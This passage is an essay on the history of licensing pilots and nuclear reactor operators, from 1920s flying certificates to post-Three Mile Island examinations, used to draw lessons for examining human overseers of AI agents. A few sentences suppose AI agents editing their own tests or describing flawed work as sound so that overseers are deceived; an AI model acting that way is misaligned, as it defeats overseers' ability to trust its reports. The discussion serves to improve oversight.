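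So a certificate did not make flying safe. The list cannshow whether certification reduced the risk, because it has no comparison group. Pilots without certificates may have died more often. Certificate holders may also have flown more or taken part in riskier displays, and the aircraft of the time could break up even when flown well.

The effect of federal licensing on safety is hard to assess, even though licensing started on a known date. The FAA's short histories of the period give no accident rates for the years before and after. Even if accident rates fell, licensing might not have been the cause, because between 1926 and 1929 the government also began to inspect aircraft, enforce traffic rules, have pilots medically examined, light the airways and put up radio beacons. The Act that introduced licences also introduced the duty to investigate accidents, so accidents would have been counted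 differently before and after.

A better comparison would be between licensed pilots and the amateurs who flew unlicensed aircraft in the same years, though it would still be imperfect because nobody inspected the amateurs' aircraft. An AI regulator that wants to know whether its licence works should therefore start counting incidents before the licence exists, and avoid introducing other safety measures at the same time as the licence.

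### Flying in cloud

A more serious problem for this view than the lack of statistics is that a test chosen by people who can already do the job will miss whatever they wrongly believe they can do. For example, in the 1920s many experienced pilots believed they could fly in cloud by sensing through their bodies whether the aircraft was level.

William Ocker, an experienced US Army pilot, learned during a medical examination in 1926 that his sense of turning could be wrong. He sat in a rotating chair, unable to see out, and had to say which way he was turning. When the chair slowed down, he felt that it was turning the other way. He and another Army pilot, Carl Crane, later used such demonstrations to show other pilots that they had the same illusions. The illusions have a physical cause, and practice doesn't remove them. The inner ear responds to changes in rotation, so a steady turn soon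 feels like no turn. In a long banked turn, people feel only a fraction of the real tilt, and even that feeling fades within minutes.

The best-known measurements came much later, in *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954). The researchers, at the University of Illinois, wanted a short course that would get an ordinary pilot out of cloud alive. The foundation of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) funded the work. The 20 volunteers, aged 19 to 60, had never flown by instruments, even in a simulated exercise. Nineteen had private certificates and one was a student, according to AOPA. Their total flying time ranged from 31 to 1,625 hours and averaged about 275.

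Each pilot flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engine aircraft that none of them had flown solo. Amber plastic covered the windows and the pilot wore blue goggles, which together blacked out the view outside but left the instruments visible. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon and two other instruments, leaving a turn indicator and the basic equipment for flying in clear weather. An instructor sat alongside and ended the attempt when the aircraft reached a dangerous state, which meant a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees, a speed above normal fast cruise, or a prolonged loss of height or direction.

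All 20 pilots reached that state, in 178 seconds on average. The slowest took eight minutes, and the two quickest took 20 seconds each. Seven were in danger within 65 seconds.

Nineteen of them flew into what pilots call a graveyard spiral. The aircraft begins to turn, and the pilot doesn't notice or misjudges the correction. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, out of a habit that works for slowing down in clear air. But in a steep bank this tightens the turn, so the nose drops further and the speed rises again.

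The pilots then had four lessons in a fixed procedure. The first step was to take both hands off the controls and rely partly on the aircraft's own stability, which Bryan and colleagues considered psychologically the hardest step. In the final test each pilot had to enter simulated cloud three times, turn round and descend under control. They succeeded in 59 of the 60 trials. The whole course, tests included, took about two hours of simulated instrument flying per pilot.

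The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having tried before. The conditions were deliberately hard, and a pilot with an artificial horizon might have lasted longer. But the change from 20 dangerous flights out of 20 to one failure in 60 trials is too large for these doubts to matter much.

The researchers chose the 20 because they lacked skill in instrument flying, so the results show how little ordinary flying experience carried over to flight in cloud. They are not evidence of experts failing, since by 1954 there were real experts in instrument flying, who helped to design the course. Ocker's experience in the chair is much better evidence that recognised experts can be wrong about their own abilities.

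The experiment also exposed a gap in the state's test. As Parks describes it, the 1926 private pilot's test did not include instrument flying, and in 1954 a person could still hold a private certificate without having done any. Bryan and colleagues wrote that some pilots without instrument training believed they could fly through such weather, while others tried to avoid it but believed they could get out if caught. A certificate is unlikely to correct these beliefs and may strengthen them.

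Pilots who heard about the Illinois course worried that it would encourage people to fly on through cloud with a procedure meant for getting out of it. In response, Bryan and colleagues added an exercise that graduates of the course could not complete, in which they had to fly by instruments to a particular place. A short course that teaches AI overseers to catch obvious faults in an agent's log could usefully end in a similar way, with a log containing a fault the course has not prepared them to catch.

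This counts against letting pioneers choose the tests unchecked, but not against practical tests themselves, which exposed the error. Experienced operators of AI agents might believe, for example, that they can tell whether an agent's work is sound from the way it describes that work. Before asking them to set an examination, a regulator could give them 50 such descriptions, half from runs with a hidden failure, and see how many they sort correctly.

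### Powered-lift aircraft: pilots before instructors

Aviation has recently had to start again with powered-lift aircraft, which take off and land vertically like helicopters but rely on wings in cruising flight. Several companies want to use them as air taxis. An applicant for a rating, the entry on a pilot's certificate for a category or type of aircraft, ordinarily needs training and a signature from an instructor who already holds that rating. When the FAA's *Pilot Training and Certification for Powered-Lift Operations* (2024) appeared, everyone with a powered-lift rating had earned it in the armed forces, and no civilian powered-lift aircraft had received type certification, the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA's *Implementation of Powered-Lift* (2025) still reported "few to no" civilian pilots with the rating.

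The FAA's answer was a temporary rule that took effect in January 2025 and expires in January 2035. FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024) explains the reasoning, and eCFR's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 120* (2024) gives the text. The rule creates a first cadre, the first qualified people who then teach and examine the rest, from the pilots whom the manufacturers already employ:

1. While the aircraft is still experimental, the FAA authorises the manufacturer's test pilots and instructor pilots to fly it as pilot in command, although they have no powered-lift rating. They must already hold a commercial certificate and an instrument rating for aeroplanes or helicopters.
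2. The instructor pilots give the test pilots 20 hours of training from the manufacturer's proposed curriculum, and sign their logbooks. The FAA's own test pilots and inspectors can take the same training.
3. The instructor pilots have nobody to teach them, so giving the 20 hours of training counts in place of receiving it. A manager at the manufacturer certifies that they gave it.
4. All of them must log 35 hours as pilot in command of a powered-lift aircraft, of which 15 can be in an advanced simulator, and meet the remaining experience requirements. The normal figure is 50 hours. They then take the practical test for the rating.
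5. Once the FAA has certified the aircraft type, the manufacturer's instructor pilots train a second group, made up of senior instructors and examiners from pilot schools, training centres and air operators. The FAA has to authorise each of these people, who also take the practical test.
6. The second group returns home, develops courses for the FAA to approve, and trains ordinary pilots.

The third step is the weakest because the company vouches for its own training. The manager's signature shows that the training took place, but not that it was good, and the manager works for a company that needs qualified pilots before it can sell many aircraft. The practical test is the main protection against this, but even there the FAA is not wholly independent, since its inspectors may have learned to fly the aircraft from the manufacturer. A certificate from an AI developer would likewise depend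 on the developer's own knowledge of its system, usually without a state test as a check.

The chain starts more firmly than the third step suggests, because everyone in it is already qualified to fly another kind of aircraft. Most of what they know about weather, navigation and air traffic still applies. But GAMA's *Comments to FAA Proposal for the Integration of Powered-Lift* (2023), from a trade association of aircraft makers, objected that the draft rule copied the route for aeroplanes and helicopters, in which pilots first become proficient in simple aircraft. The final rule still required an earlier certificate for most of its shortcuts, but reduced the hours in command from 50 to 35.

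The FAA also requires the pilot in command to hold a separate rating for each type of the new aircraft, because the types differ in controls and handling and the agency did not have enough operating data to group them. This is sensible when data are scarce, but it would be burdensome to copy in AI. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, whereas an overseer who needed a new rating for every frontier model might have to requalify several times a year.

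A pilot can take the test for a first powered-lift type rating without the instrument part. The FAA then restricts the rating to flight in visual conditions, and a commercial pilot has two calendar months to pass the instrument tests. After that, the rating is invalid until the pilot passes them.

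## Nuclear power before 1979: a state examination built on borrowed expertise

A bad pilot in 1910 endangered mainly himself and a few spectators, so the public could let the pioneers learn from their crashes. A bad reactor operator could contaminate a town, and the people who live near a reactor don't choose its operators and can't judge them. They also can't wait for the profession to learn from its accidents, because those accidents would harm them.

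On this view the state should examine operators from the first day, borrowing the expertise it needs from the nearest established fields. The examination will be imperfect, but it will stop some people who plainly don't understand the plant, and it gives the state a licence it can refuse or withdraw. People in neighbouring fields also know a good deal. By the mid-1950s engineers had run steam plants for generations, and the US Navy was training crews for its first nuclear submarines.

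The argument depends on the borrowed knowledge fitting the new machine where it matters most, and on someone noticing in time if it doesn't. The American nuclear industry tested both assumptions between 1955 and 1979.

### Congress overrules the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, did not want to license operators. It thought licensing burdensome and unnecessary, according to the *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In May 1954, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss met members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to discuss the bill that would open nuclear power to private companies. He argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker answered that pulling the wrong lever might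 be "of interest to the public generally", not only to the company.

Bricker's point was that an operator's mistake would harm people other than the owner, and it holds even if the owner is the better judge of operators. Strauss still had a reasonable case, since an owner knows its plant better than any official and stands to lose a very expensive machine if an operator makes a mistake. The committee sided with Bricker. According to the summary in the NRC's *Related Documents and Other Resources*, Section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed the AEC to prescribe uniform conditions for licensing operators.

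The AEC drafted its rule in the spring of 1955 and kept its own role as small as it could. It required applicants to pass a test and a medical examination, and left the rest to plant owners. Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff, told the commissioners that they should follow the agency that licensed pilots. He said that agency examined "a man's competence, his health" and left management to decide whether he was reliable and trustworthy.

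The comparison with pilots was weaker than it looked. A flight examiner can create some of the danger during the test by closing the throttle and watching the candidate land without power. Examiners could not safely drain the coolant from a working reactor, so candidates could only describe how they would respond to a leak. A realistic simulator would have helped, but simulators were still new when the AEC revised its rule in the early 1970s.

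The AEC also had no equivalent of the veterans who had examined the first licensed pilots. In 1955, nobody had run a large commercial power reactor in the United States, because the country did not have one yet.

### Renewal without a second examination

The 1955 rule lasted about fifteen years without major changes. Operators had to renew their licences every two years, but they only had to present evidence that they had worked safely and competently, not pass another examination.

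This was a sensible system for the plants of the time. In any two years, about 98 percent of operators had the chance to watch or take part in start-ups, shutdowns and transients (sudden changes in a plant's condition). A good record therefore covered at least some of the difficult parts of the job.

By the late 1960s companies were building much larger plants, which would run continuously for far longer. An operator at such a plant might spend most of two years watching steady dials, then renew the licence based on a record in which nothing had gone wrong. The AEC's staff noticed this problem without an accident having prompted them. Overseers of AI agents could face the same problem. As the agents become more reliable, a clean record will show less about how an overseer would handle a failure.

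The staff proposed requalification, the renewed training or testing that a person needs to keep a licence. The rule that took effect in September 1973 required plants to provide requalification programmes, with lectures and on-the-job training, for operators and senior operators. To renew a licence, a person had to complete the programme or pass a new examination. Plants could use simulators in these programmes if the simulators reproduced the "general operating characteristics" of the plant.

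That condition suited start-ups and shutdowns better than emergencies. A simulator could meet the condition by behaving like the plant in ordinary operation, yet behave quite differently from the plant in an unusual accident.

### Remick's warning

Forrest Remick had been an operator, senior operator, trainer and examiner before he became an administrator at Penn State University. In October 1975 he asked, in the title of an article in the magazine *Nuclear News*, whether the industry's training was a boon or a boondoggle.

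Remick granted that training had improved significantly over the previous 10 or 15 years, but he complained that it aimed at passing examinations rather than understanding reactors. He found too much rote memorization, too many indifferent training coordinators and too little professionalism among operators. He was also unsure whether the NRC's examinations fully covered what was most important to safe operation.

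In the NRC's account, this was one man's impression, with no figures to show how common the faults were. It still deserves some weight, because Remick had seen the system from four sides and wrote more than three years before the accident made such criticism popular. The problem he described is also plausible. An operator who has memorised the right response to each item on a list can score as well as one who knows why the responses are right, but is less prepared when the plant does something that is not on the list.

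### The morning of 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, kept its cooling water under enough pressure to keep it liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressuriser helped control the pressure. It normally held water with a bubble of steam on top, which could shrink or expand to absorb sudden changes in pressure. A relief valve would open if the pressure rose too high.

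Early on 28 March 1979, a fault elsewhere in the plant made the pressure rise. The relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and coolant began to pour out.

The crew's first mistake was to take a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that the operators did not heed other indications of the leak. They could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but they did not do so for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

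Their second mistake was to infer from the rising water level in the pressuriser that the system had plenty of water. But the pressure was falling, which fits a leak. The level was rising because the open valve at the top of the pressuriser drew water towards it, while coolant elsewhere turned to steam and pushed in still more. The pressuriser could therefore look full while the reactor was running short of water.

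The emergency cooling system had meanwhile started automatically and was pumping in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators worried that the pressuriser would fill completely, a condition known as "going solid", and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the cooling system held. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, so the full emergency flow would probably have kept up with it, but the reduced flow could not.

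The crew had the information to work out what was happening. The panel showed the temperature and pressure of the coolant, which together determine whether water boils. At 310°C, for example, water stays liquid under 150 atmospheres of pressure but boils under 90. An operator who compared the two readings with a table of boiling points could have seen that the coolant was turning into steam. But no instrument made the comparison, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Several hours passed before anyone understood what was happening and flooded the core, and by then the reactor was beyond repair.

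### What the operators had learned

The Kemeny Commission found that training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and that the plant's candidates scored above the national average on the licensing examinations and operating tests. Operators at most other plants held the same licence with lower marks, so there is little reason to think that another crew would have done much better.

The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had too few training staff and left the content of operator training to instructors who had no more formal education than their students. The programme did not emphasise a fundamental understanding of the reactor. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, gave part of the training on a simulator, but its training department had no formal syllabuses and little contact with the company's designers.

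The simulator did not prepare operators for accidents in which several things failed at once. Before the accident, nobody had programmed it to show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, so it could not reproduce the pair of readings that confused the crew. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that pressure and level always moved in the same direction on the simulator. Citing the NRC-funded Rogovin report, Devanney adds that the simulator stopped if a trainee let the pressuriser fill completely with water.

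Trainees therefore found out immediately when they had let in too much water, but they could not practise handling the kind of leak in which letting in too little would destroy the core. They had the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition, but on a simulator that behaved differently from the plant.

So the operators were following their training when they cut the emergency flow, as the American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* emphasises. Instructors had carefully taught them to fear a full pressuriser, but apparently neither the instructors nor the regulators who tested them had stressed the relationship between pressure and boiling point.

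### Did naval experience mislead them?

One explanation is that the rule against going solid came from the Navy and did not suit a commercial plant. All four control-room operators named in Devanney's *TMI Lessons* were Navy veterans. James Mahaffey, who wrote *Atomic Accidents*, argues in an article published by Microsoft that the Navy's ban was based on its submarine reactors, which were compact, light and very low in power compared with commercial ones. A low-power reactor also gives off less heat after it shuts down, so cutting back the cooling water is probably less risky.

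This plausibly explains where the rule came from, but it explains less well why the crew obeyed it that morning. They had also learned the rule in their civilian training, in the classroom and on the simulator, so an operator who had never been to sea would have known it too. The rule also had a good purpose in a commercial plant, where the steam bubble protects the pipes from the shock of a closing valve or a starting pump. The mistake was to put preserving the bubble ahead of keeping the core under water.

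An earlier accident suggests the same thing. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same supplier, also turned off the emergency cooling during a similar leak. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor there, argues in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that operators were trained to respond this way to the symptoms they saw, and that tunnel vision and bad procedures made matters worse. Derivan has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but two crews at two plants made the same mistake, so the cause probably lay in something they shared. Comparing how crews with and without naval veterans handled the same simulated leak would have shown how much the Navy contributed to the mistake.

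Metropolitan Edison relied too casually on naval experience. It never asked its veterans for permission to see their Navy records, so it did not know how well they had performed on the Navy's reactors. A deployer that hires AI overseers from air traffic control or network security could at least check how well they did in their previous jobs.

### Did the examination test the wrong things?

The other explanation is that the examination was flawed. Any specialist in testing could have corrected one flaw, which was that candidates needed only an average of 70 percent and could pass despite failing the part on emergency procedures and equipment. If an examination had seven sections of equal weight, a candidate who scored 77 percent in six of them and 28 percent in emergency procedures would pass with an average of exactly 70. After the accident the NRC raised the pass mark and set a minimum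 for each section.

However, the Kemeny Commission's findings on training do not show that the operators on duty had failed the emergency section, and their plant's above-average scores make a failure less likely. A minimum mark on that section might have kept some weak candidates out of other control rooms without changing anything at Three Mile Island.

The content of the examination mattered more. An examiner in 1978 could have asked what to do if the pressure was falling, the pressuriser level was rising and the emergency pumps were running. If Derivan is right about the training, many good candidates would have said to cut back the pumps, and the examiner might well have marked them correct. That answer was wrong, and a stricter pass mark would then have favoured candidates who had learned it thoroughly.

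The examination tested the wrong things because its writers had the same gap in their knowledge as the operators who took it. The Kemeny Commission concluded that this misunderstanding existed within the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much, and had paid too little attention to small leaks, where operators' decisions could matter a great deal.

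The correct answer was known 13 months before Three Mile Island. After the earlier accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling and that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. One exam question based on his memorandum would have been more useful than a higher pass mark, but someone would have had to tell the examiners about his warning.

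Examiners of AI overseers could inherit a mistake in much the same way. Software engineers usually treat a program that passes its tests as probably sound, which is a good rule when the programmer is honest. If the examiners taught overseers this rule, an agent that had edited its own tests would deceive even the best students. A regulator that borrows such rules would do well to collect reports of near misses from the start and have the examiners read them.

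### Faults that no examination could mend

Even an excellent examination would have left operators with a bad control room. The valve light showed whether the valve had power, not whether it had closed. Some key indicators were out of the operators' sight. The alarm system could not suppress trivial alarms so that the crew could attend to the important ones. A dashboard for AI agents could mislead an overseer as the valve light did if it showed that a stop command had gone out but not whether the agents had stopped.

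The written procedures were little better. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that operators would have a loss-of-coolant accident unless they closed the backup valve. The commission thought that the procedures relevant to the accident were at least very confusing, and that a reader could take them to recommend the actions that caused the damage.

Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this did not explain why they turned it down. Given the faults in training, procedures, design and learning from past incidents, it considered an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations written by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that most investigators blamed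 a combination of such factors. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but had not considered most of them important.

A very good operator might have saved the plant by distrusting the light or comparing pressure with temperature amid the alarms. But a licensing system cannot count on such a person being on every shift, and a test hard enough to select only such people would probably have left many control rooms empty. Fitting an indicator that showed the valve's actual position would have been cheaper.

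The accident does not show that Strauss was right, either. As he wanted, the AEC had largely left owners to train operators and judge their character, and the Kemeny Commission found the training at Three Mile Island poor. In 1979 the rules still did not require anyone to check a candidate's psychological fitness or criminal record. Without a state examination to prepare for, an owner might have trained its operators more thoughtfully, but Metropolitan Edison's record gives little reason to expect it.

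## Nuclear power after 1979: training derived from the job, and licences for plants not yet running

The operators at Three Mile Island held valid licences and did much of what their instructors had taught them. The NRC therefore had to reconsider what operators should learn. It could not rely on experienced operators alone for the answer, because two experienced crews had mishandled the same kind of leak in the same way.

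Another possibility is to base training on the machine's design. Even if nobody has run the machine for long, analysts can work out from the design what operators will have to do and know, including in accidents that have never happened. A simulator can then put trainees through more serious failures in a week than they would meet in a career. The regulator can inspect the training programme as well as examine each candidate, since a mistake in the programme affects everyone who takes it.

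This view answers the circular argument better than the previous two, because the standard comes from the job, not from the habits of the people who have done it. But someone has to understand the design well enough to derive the job from it, and the simulator has to behave like the real plant.

### A harder examination

The examination changed fastest. According to the NRC's *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*, a letter of March 1980 raised the overall pass mark from 70 to 80 percent, with at least 70 percent required in every section, and added sections on thermodynamics and on heat transfer and fluid flow. After September 1981, the examination also included a test on a simulator.

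The new exam sections probably mattered more than the ten-point rise in the pass mark. The crew at Three Mile Island needed to know when water boils under pressure, and a candidate who understands this but scores 75 percent is safer than one who scores 85 percent without understanding it. The NRC's history gives no reason for choosing 80 percent over, say, 75 or 85.

The NRC also began requiring each crew to have two senior operators instead of one, plus a shift technical adviser with a degree in engineering or science (or the equivalent) and special training in accidents. This gave the control room someone who could reason from first principles, without requiring that ability of every operator.

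### The dispute over degrees

Two NRC commissioners wanted to go further. In 1981 Victor Gilinsky favoured a bachelor's degree or equivalent for senior operators and shift supervisors, and John Ahearne wanted one for ordinary operators as well. The industry objected, and the commissioners asked for an outside panel.

The panel consisted of six federal employees who were experts in managing personnel. Only one had experience of nuclear plant operations, which was deliberate, since the NRC wanted a fresh perspective. The panel visited plants and simulators, held a workshop with the industry, and argued strongly against the requirement in 1982. The NRC records these reasons:

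- good graduates were unlikely to want a job as a reactor operator;
- those who took the job would probably leave soon or perform poorly;
- plants would lose able and experienced operators who had no degree, and would have fewer capable applicants to choose from;
- in similar jobs, with high stress and a constant need for vigilance, the available evidence did not show that graduates necessarily did better.

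The last reason is the most important because it concerns validity, while the others concern the labour market, and higher pay might have overcome some of them. If graduates had clearly been safer operators, the NRC could have phased the requirement in, as Gilinsky and Ahearne proposed. Without such evidence, a degree requirement would have excluded people for lacking a qualification that nobody had shown the job needed.

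The panel did see the value of having a trained engineer available in abnormal situations. It recommended a "shift engineer" with a relevant degree, who would be on site but mostly outside the control room. A deployer of AI agents could similarly have a machine learning specialist on call, and choose its overseers for their vigilance.

The NRC took several more years to decide whether to require degrees. In December 1988 it proposed a rule that senior operators must have an engineering degree. It withdrew the proposal in August 1989 and instead issued a policy statement encouraging plants to help their operators study for degrees.

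### From the job to the course

In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training within twelve months. The NRC's staff missed the deadline, but in February 1984 they proposed a "systems approach to training". Each plant would work out what its jobs required, and the NRC would judge whether the resulting programme was appropriate and effective, rather than prescribe operators' education, experience and courses.

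The NRC's operator licensing rules, eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, define the approach by five elements. They are easier to follow with an example, such as the stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island:

1. Analysts study the job systematically. They find that operators must recognise a leak through the relief valve and close the backup valve, and that this requires knowing how pressure affects boiling.
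2. They turn each task into a learning objective, which describes what a trainee should be able to do after training. For instance, a trainee who sees pressure falling while the pressuriser level rises should identify the leak and isolate it.
3. Instructors design and teach the course from these objectives. This one would need classes on boiling and practice on a simulator.
4. They test whether each trainee has mastered the objectives during the training.
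5. They then look at how trained people perform in the actual job, and revise the course accordingly.

Before 1979, the industry was particularly bad at the fifth step. Under a working systems approach, someone would have had the job of turning the engineer's warning after Davis-Besse into a lesson.

The NRC's examinations draw on a parallel list, the catalogue of knowledge and abilities. Each type of reactor has its own catalogue of statements about what an operator must know or be able to do. Each statement is rated from 1 to 5 for its importance to safety, where 5 means essential. According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* (2016), examiners normally leave out anything rated below 2.5. Exam writers then select statements systematically and at random from three groups: emergencies and abnormal events, plant systems, and general knowledge.

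Random selection makes it harder for instructors to teach only what is likely to come up. Rejected candidates and sceptical outsiders can also check the questions against the catalogue. But an item that the experts omit or underrate is unlikely to appear in any examination. If the industry had drawn up such a catalogue in 1978, its experts might well have given a high rating to keeping the pressuriser from filling up.

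The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* advises developers of a new design to derive the catalogue from an analysis of the tasks, and to have subject-matter experts, including people who have worked at an operating reactor, rate the importance of its items. The approach still relies on experience with older reactors, but uses it to judge a catalogue derived from the new design, which is safer than having veterans write the catalogue from memory.

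### The industry accredits itself

The staff's proposal alarmed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities had founded after the accident to raise their own standards. INPO was already developing an accreditation system for training programmes. Its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the commissioners in 1984 that a training rule would "end the march to excellence", because plants would settle for meeting the rule.

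The commissioners largely gave way. In March 1985 they endorsed INPO's accreditation and agreed not to issue new training rules for two years if the industry kept its promises. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes and had yet to accredit another 610. Its president, Zack Pate, promised tight deadlines and said utilities that missed them would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

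The NRC's staff reviewed the first two years and concluded that accreditation was effective. They assessed the programmes but did not compare how crews performed before and after, and their agency had already decided to rely on the programmes. Accreditation still had an advantage over government inspection in the 1980s, because INPO could draw on the utilities' experience of running reactors.

A federal appeals court ended the voluntary arrangement in April 1990. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had sued, and the court agreed that "nonmandatory suggestions" did not satisfy Congress's order that the NRC set requirements. The NRC's staff then drafted a detailed rule, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it because they feared it would disrupt programmes they thought were working. According to the NRC, the rule they approved in 1993 made performance-based training compulsory without imposing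 changes on INPO's accreditation. The rule wasn't much of a test of Wilkinson's fear, since it required little that the industry was not already doing.

### Compulsory re-examination, 1987 to 1994

Accreditation did not show whether a particular operator was still competent ten years after qualifying. A 1983 internal audit found that the NRC had conducted no requalification examinations and had approved licence renewals automatically to avoid a backlog. Senior staff conceded problems but thought the audit exaggerated them.

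In February 1987 the commissioners voted three to two to require every operator to pass an examination given by the NRC during the six-year term of the licence. Each year the NRC would examine about 20 percent of operators, chosen at random. The examination would include a written paper about 60 percent as long as the one for new candidates, a simulator test, and a walk-through, in which an examiner asks a candidate to carry out or describe particular tasks.

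Within months of the programme's start, at a public meeting in September 1987, the industry complained that operators were under great stress because their licences were now at risk. The examinations emphasised theory and memorisation and did not match what plants taught, so plants had to give hurried extra lessons to the operators the NRC had picked. According to the NRC, highly experienced operators were resigning or transferring to avoid the examination. NRC staff suspended the programme because of the possible effect on safety.

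The industry had an obvious interest in making the examination look harmful, and the NRC's histories don't give the number of operators who left. It is also unclear who they were. If they would have failed, the examination was working as intended, though perhaps a little harshly. But an operator with 15 years of good work might also have refused to stake a career on half-forgotten theory, and losing that person would have made the plant less safe. This second explanation is quite plausible because the examination matched the job poorly. An AI regulator that re-examines overseers should record who leaves and how well they had performed, or it will face the same uncertainty.

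The staff tried a new version at the H.B. Robinson plant in December 1987 and introduced it everywhere in January 1989. About 80 percent of the content now came from the plant's own plan, and the NRC could supply the rest. To pass, an operator had to:

- perform every "critical task" assigned to that operator on the simulator correctly;
- complete eight of ten practical tasks in the walk-through, and answer 70 percent of the questions about them;
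- score 80 percent on each of two written papers.

This was much closer to the job, but the first condition was severe. Suppose a good operator faces ten critical tasks and has a 98 percent chance of performing each one correctly. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one good operator in five would fail. Some severity was justified, since a mistake on a critical task could damage a reactor. But it's hard to tell from a single session whether an operator makes such mistakes once in 50 attempts or once in ten.

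The stress continued. One shift supervisor said the week of examinations was worse than a year in Vietnam. In a 1991 study, the NRC's human factors specialists identified three main causes of undue stress: the programme kept changing, examiners interpreted the standards differently, and the simulator test depended on those individual critical tasks.

The NRC therefore began to grade the crew as a whole, first in a trial at the Oconee plant in July 1991 and then more widely over the next two years. Examiners judged whether the crew had performed the critical tasks, and left the plant to evaluate each individual on the simulator. Crews run reactors together, so this came closer to measuring real performance. It also encouraged operators to correct each other's mistakes, which individual grading does not reward. However, a weak operator can pass because the rest of the crew is strong. A weak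 AI overseer could pass as part of a team in the same way, or when tested alongside a capable AI assistant, since the two are in effect a crew.

By 1992 NRC staff thought the agency's own requalification examinations were no longer necessary. They argued that many failures came from weak training programmes rather than weak individuals, so inspecting the programmes was a better use of examiners' time. The requirement for NRC examinations ended in March 1994. Plants still had to test their operators, and the NRC inspected how they did it.

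This is a defensible use of scarce examiners, but it depends on the results of earlier tests of individuals. The NRC could trace failures to training programmes because it had examined people from many plants under similar conditions. A regulator that inspected only programmes from the start would have lacked those results and could have mistaken a well-documented course for a good one.

The NRC kept the examination for new operators but gradually gave plants a larger part in it. In 1994 it refused to let a Virginia utility write its own examinations, citing independence and objectivity. A few months later, NRC staff proposed letting plants do more of the examination work, partly because the staff expected budget cuts. Since 1999 the NRC has let plants draft the examinations for its approval.

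Examiners' judgement also remained open to dispute. In 2012 a candidate for a senior licence went before the NRC's licensing board to challenge the grading of the simulator test. The candidate won in 2014 and received the licence. A review team then recommended 23 changes to the licensing programme.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, days after publishing its new licensing rule, the NRC shut down a reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. Investigators found that this had gone on for at least five months. Staff had also read magazines, played video games and held rubber band fights in the control room. The NRC said it had never before closed a plant for operator misconduct.

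These operators had licences, and nothing suggests that they lacked the knowledge to run the plant, so a harder examination or a better simulator would not have helped. An examination tests what operators can do when they are awake, watched and trying to pass, and they may not do the same at four in the morning when the dials have not moved for weeks.

INPO had come closer to finding the problem. In 1984 it reported that unwillingness to enforce standards was widespread among managers at Peach Bottom. Later inspections found little improvement, and the company changed little until the NRC closed the plant. INPO then told the company's board that the highest levels of management were fundamentally to blame, and the president and chairman took early retirement. The reactor restarted in March 1989. INPO's main threat was public embarrassment, which seems to have worked much better once the plant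 was losing money.

Overseers of AI agents can be inattentive without falling asleep. They may approve each request within two seconds, and their records will look busy. An unannounced fault planted during an ordinary shift would reveal this inattention, which a scheduled test would miss. The test works only if managers want to know the result and act on it.

### Licences for an unfinished plant

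A new reactor needs qualified operators before it has fuel, so some of them must qualify without having run it. In early 1984, 11 American plants were within months of applying for operating licences, and experienced operators were scarce. The NRC's staff had proposed requiring senior operators to have at least four years of control room experience. The commissioners voted three to two for most of an industry plan that gave credit for naval service, a degree and simulator training. The plan required two years of experience for senior operators and one year for others, and the experience did not have to be in a power plant. Commissioner Gilinsky called this "a feeble approach". The shortage may not have been the only reason for the lower standard, but it clearly made a higher one harder to adopt.

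The training of operators for the two reactors that Southern Nuclear built at Vogtle, in Georgia, is a modern example of this method. The reactors were of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, and the NRC had a catalogue of knowledge and abilities written specifically for it. In October 2016, after nearly four years of training, the first group of operators passed the NRC's three-week examination, which included a written paper, simulator tests and practical tasks. They did not yet have their licences, despite the title of World Nuclear News' *First Vogtle operators licensed* (2016). They first had to complete six months of pre-operational testing, in which operators can work with the plant's real equipment before the fuel arrives.

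The NRC normally wants a simulator that matches a particular plant, but Vogtle's control room design was still unfinished. Southern Nuclear therefore asked the NRC to approve the simulator separately, which the rules allowed. The NRC checked that the simulator represented the standard AP1000 design closely enough for a fair examination.

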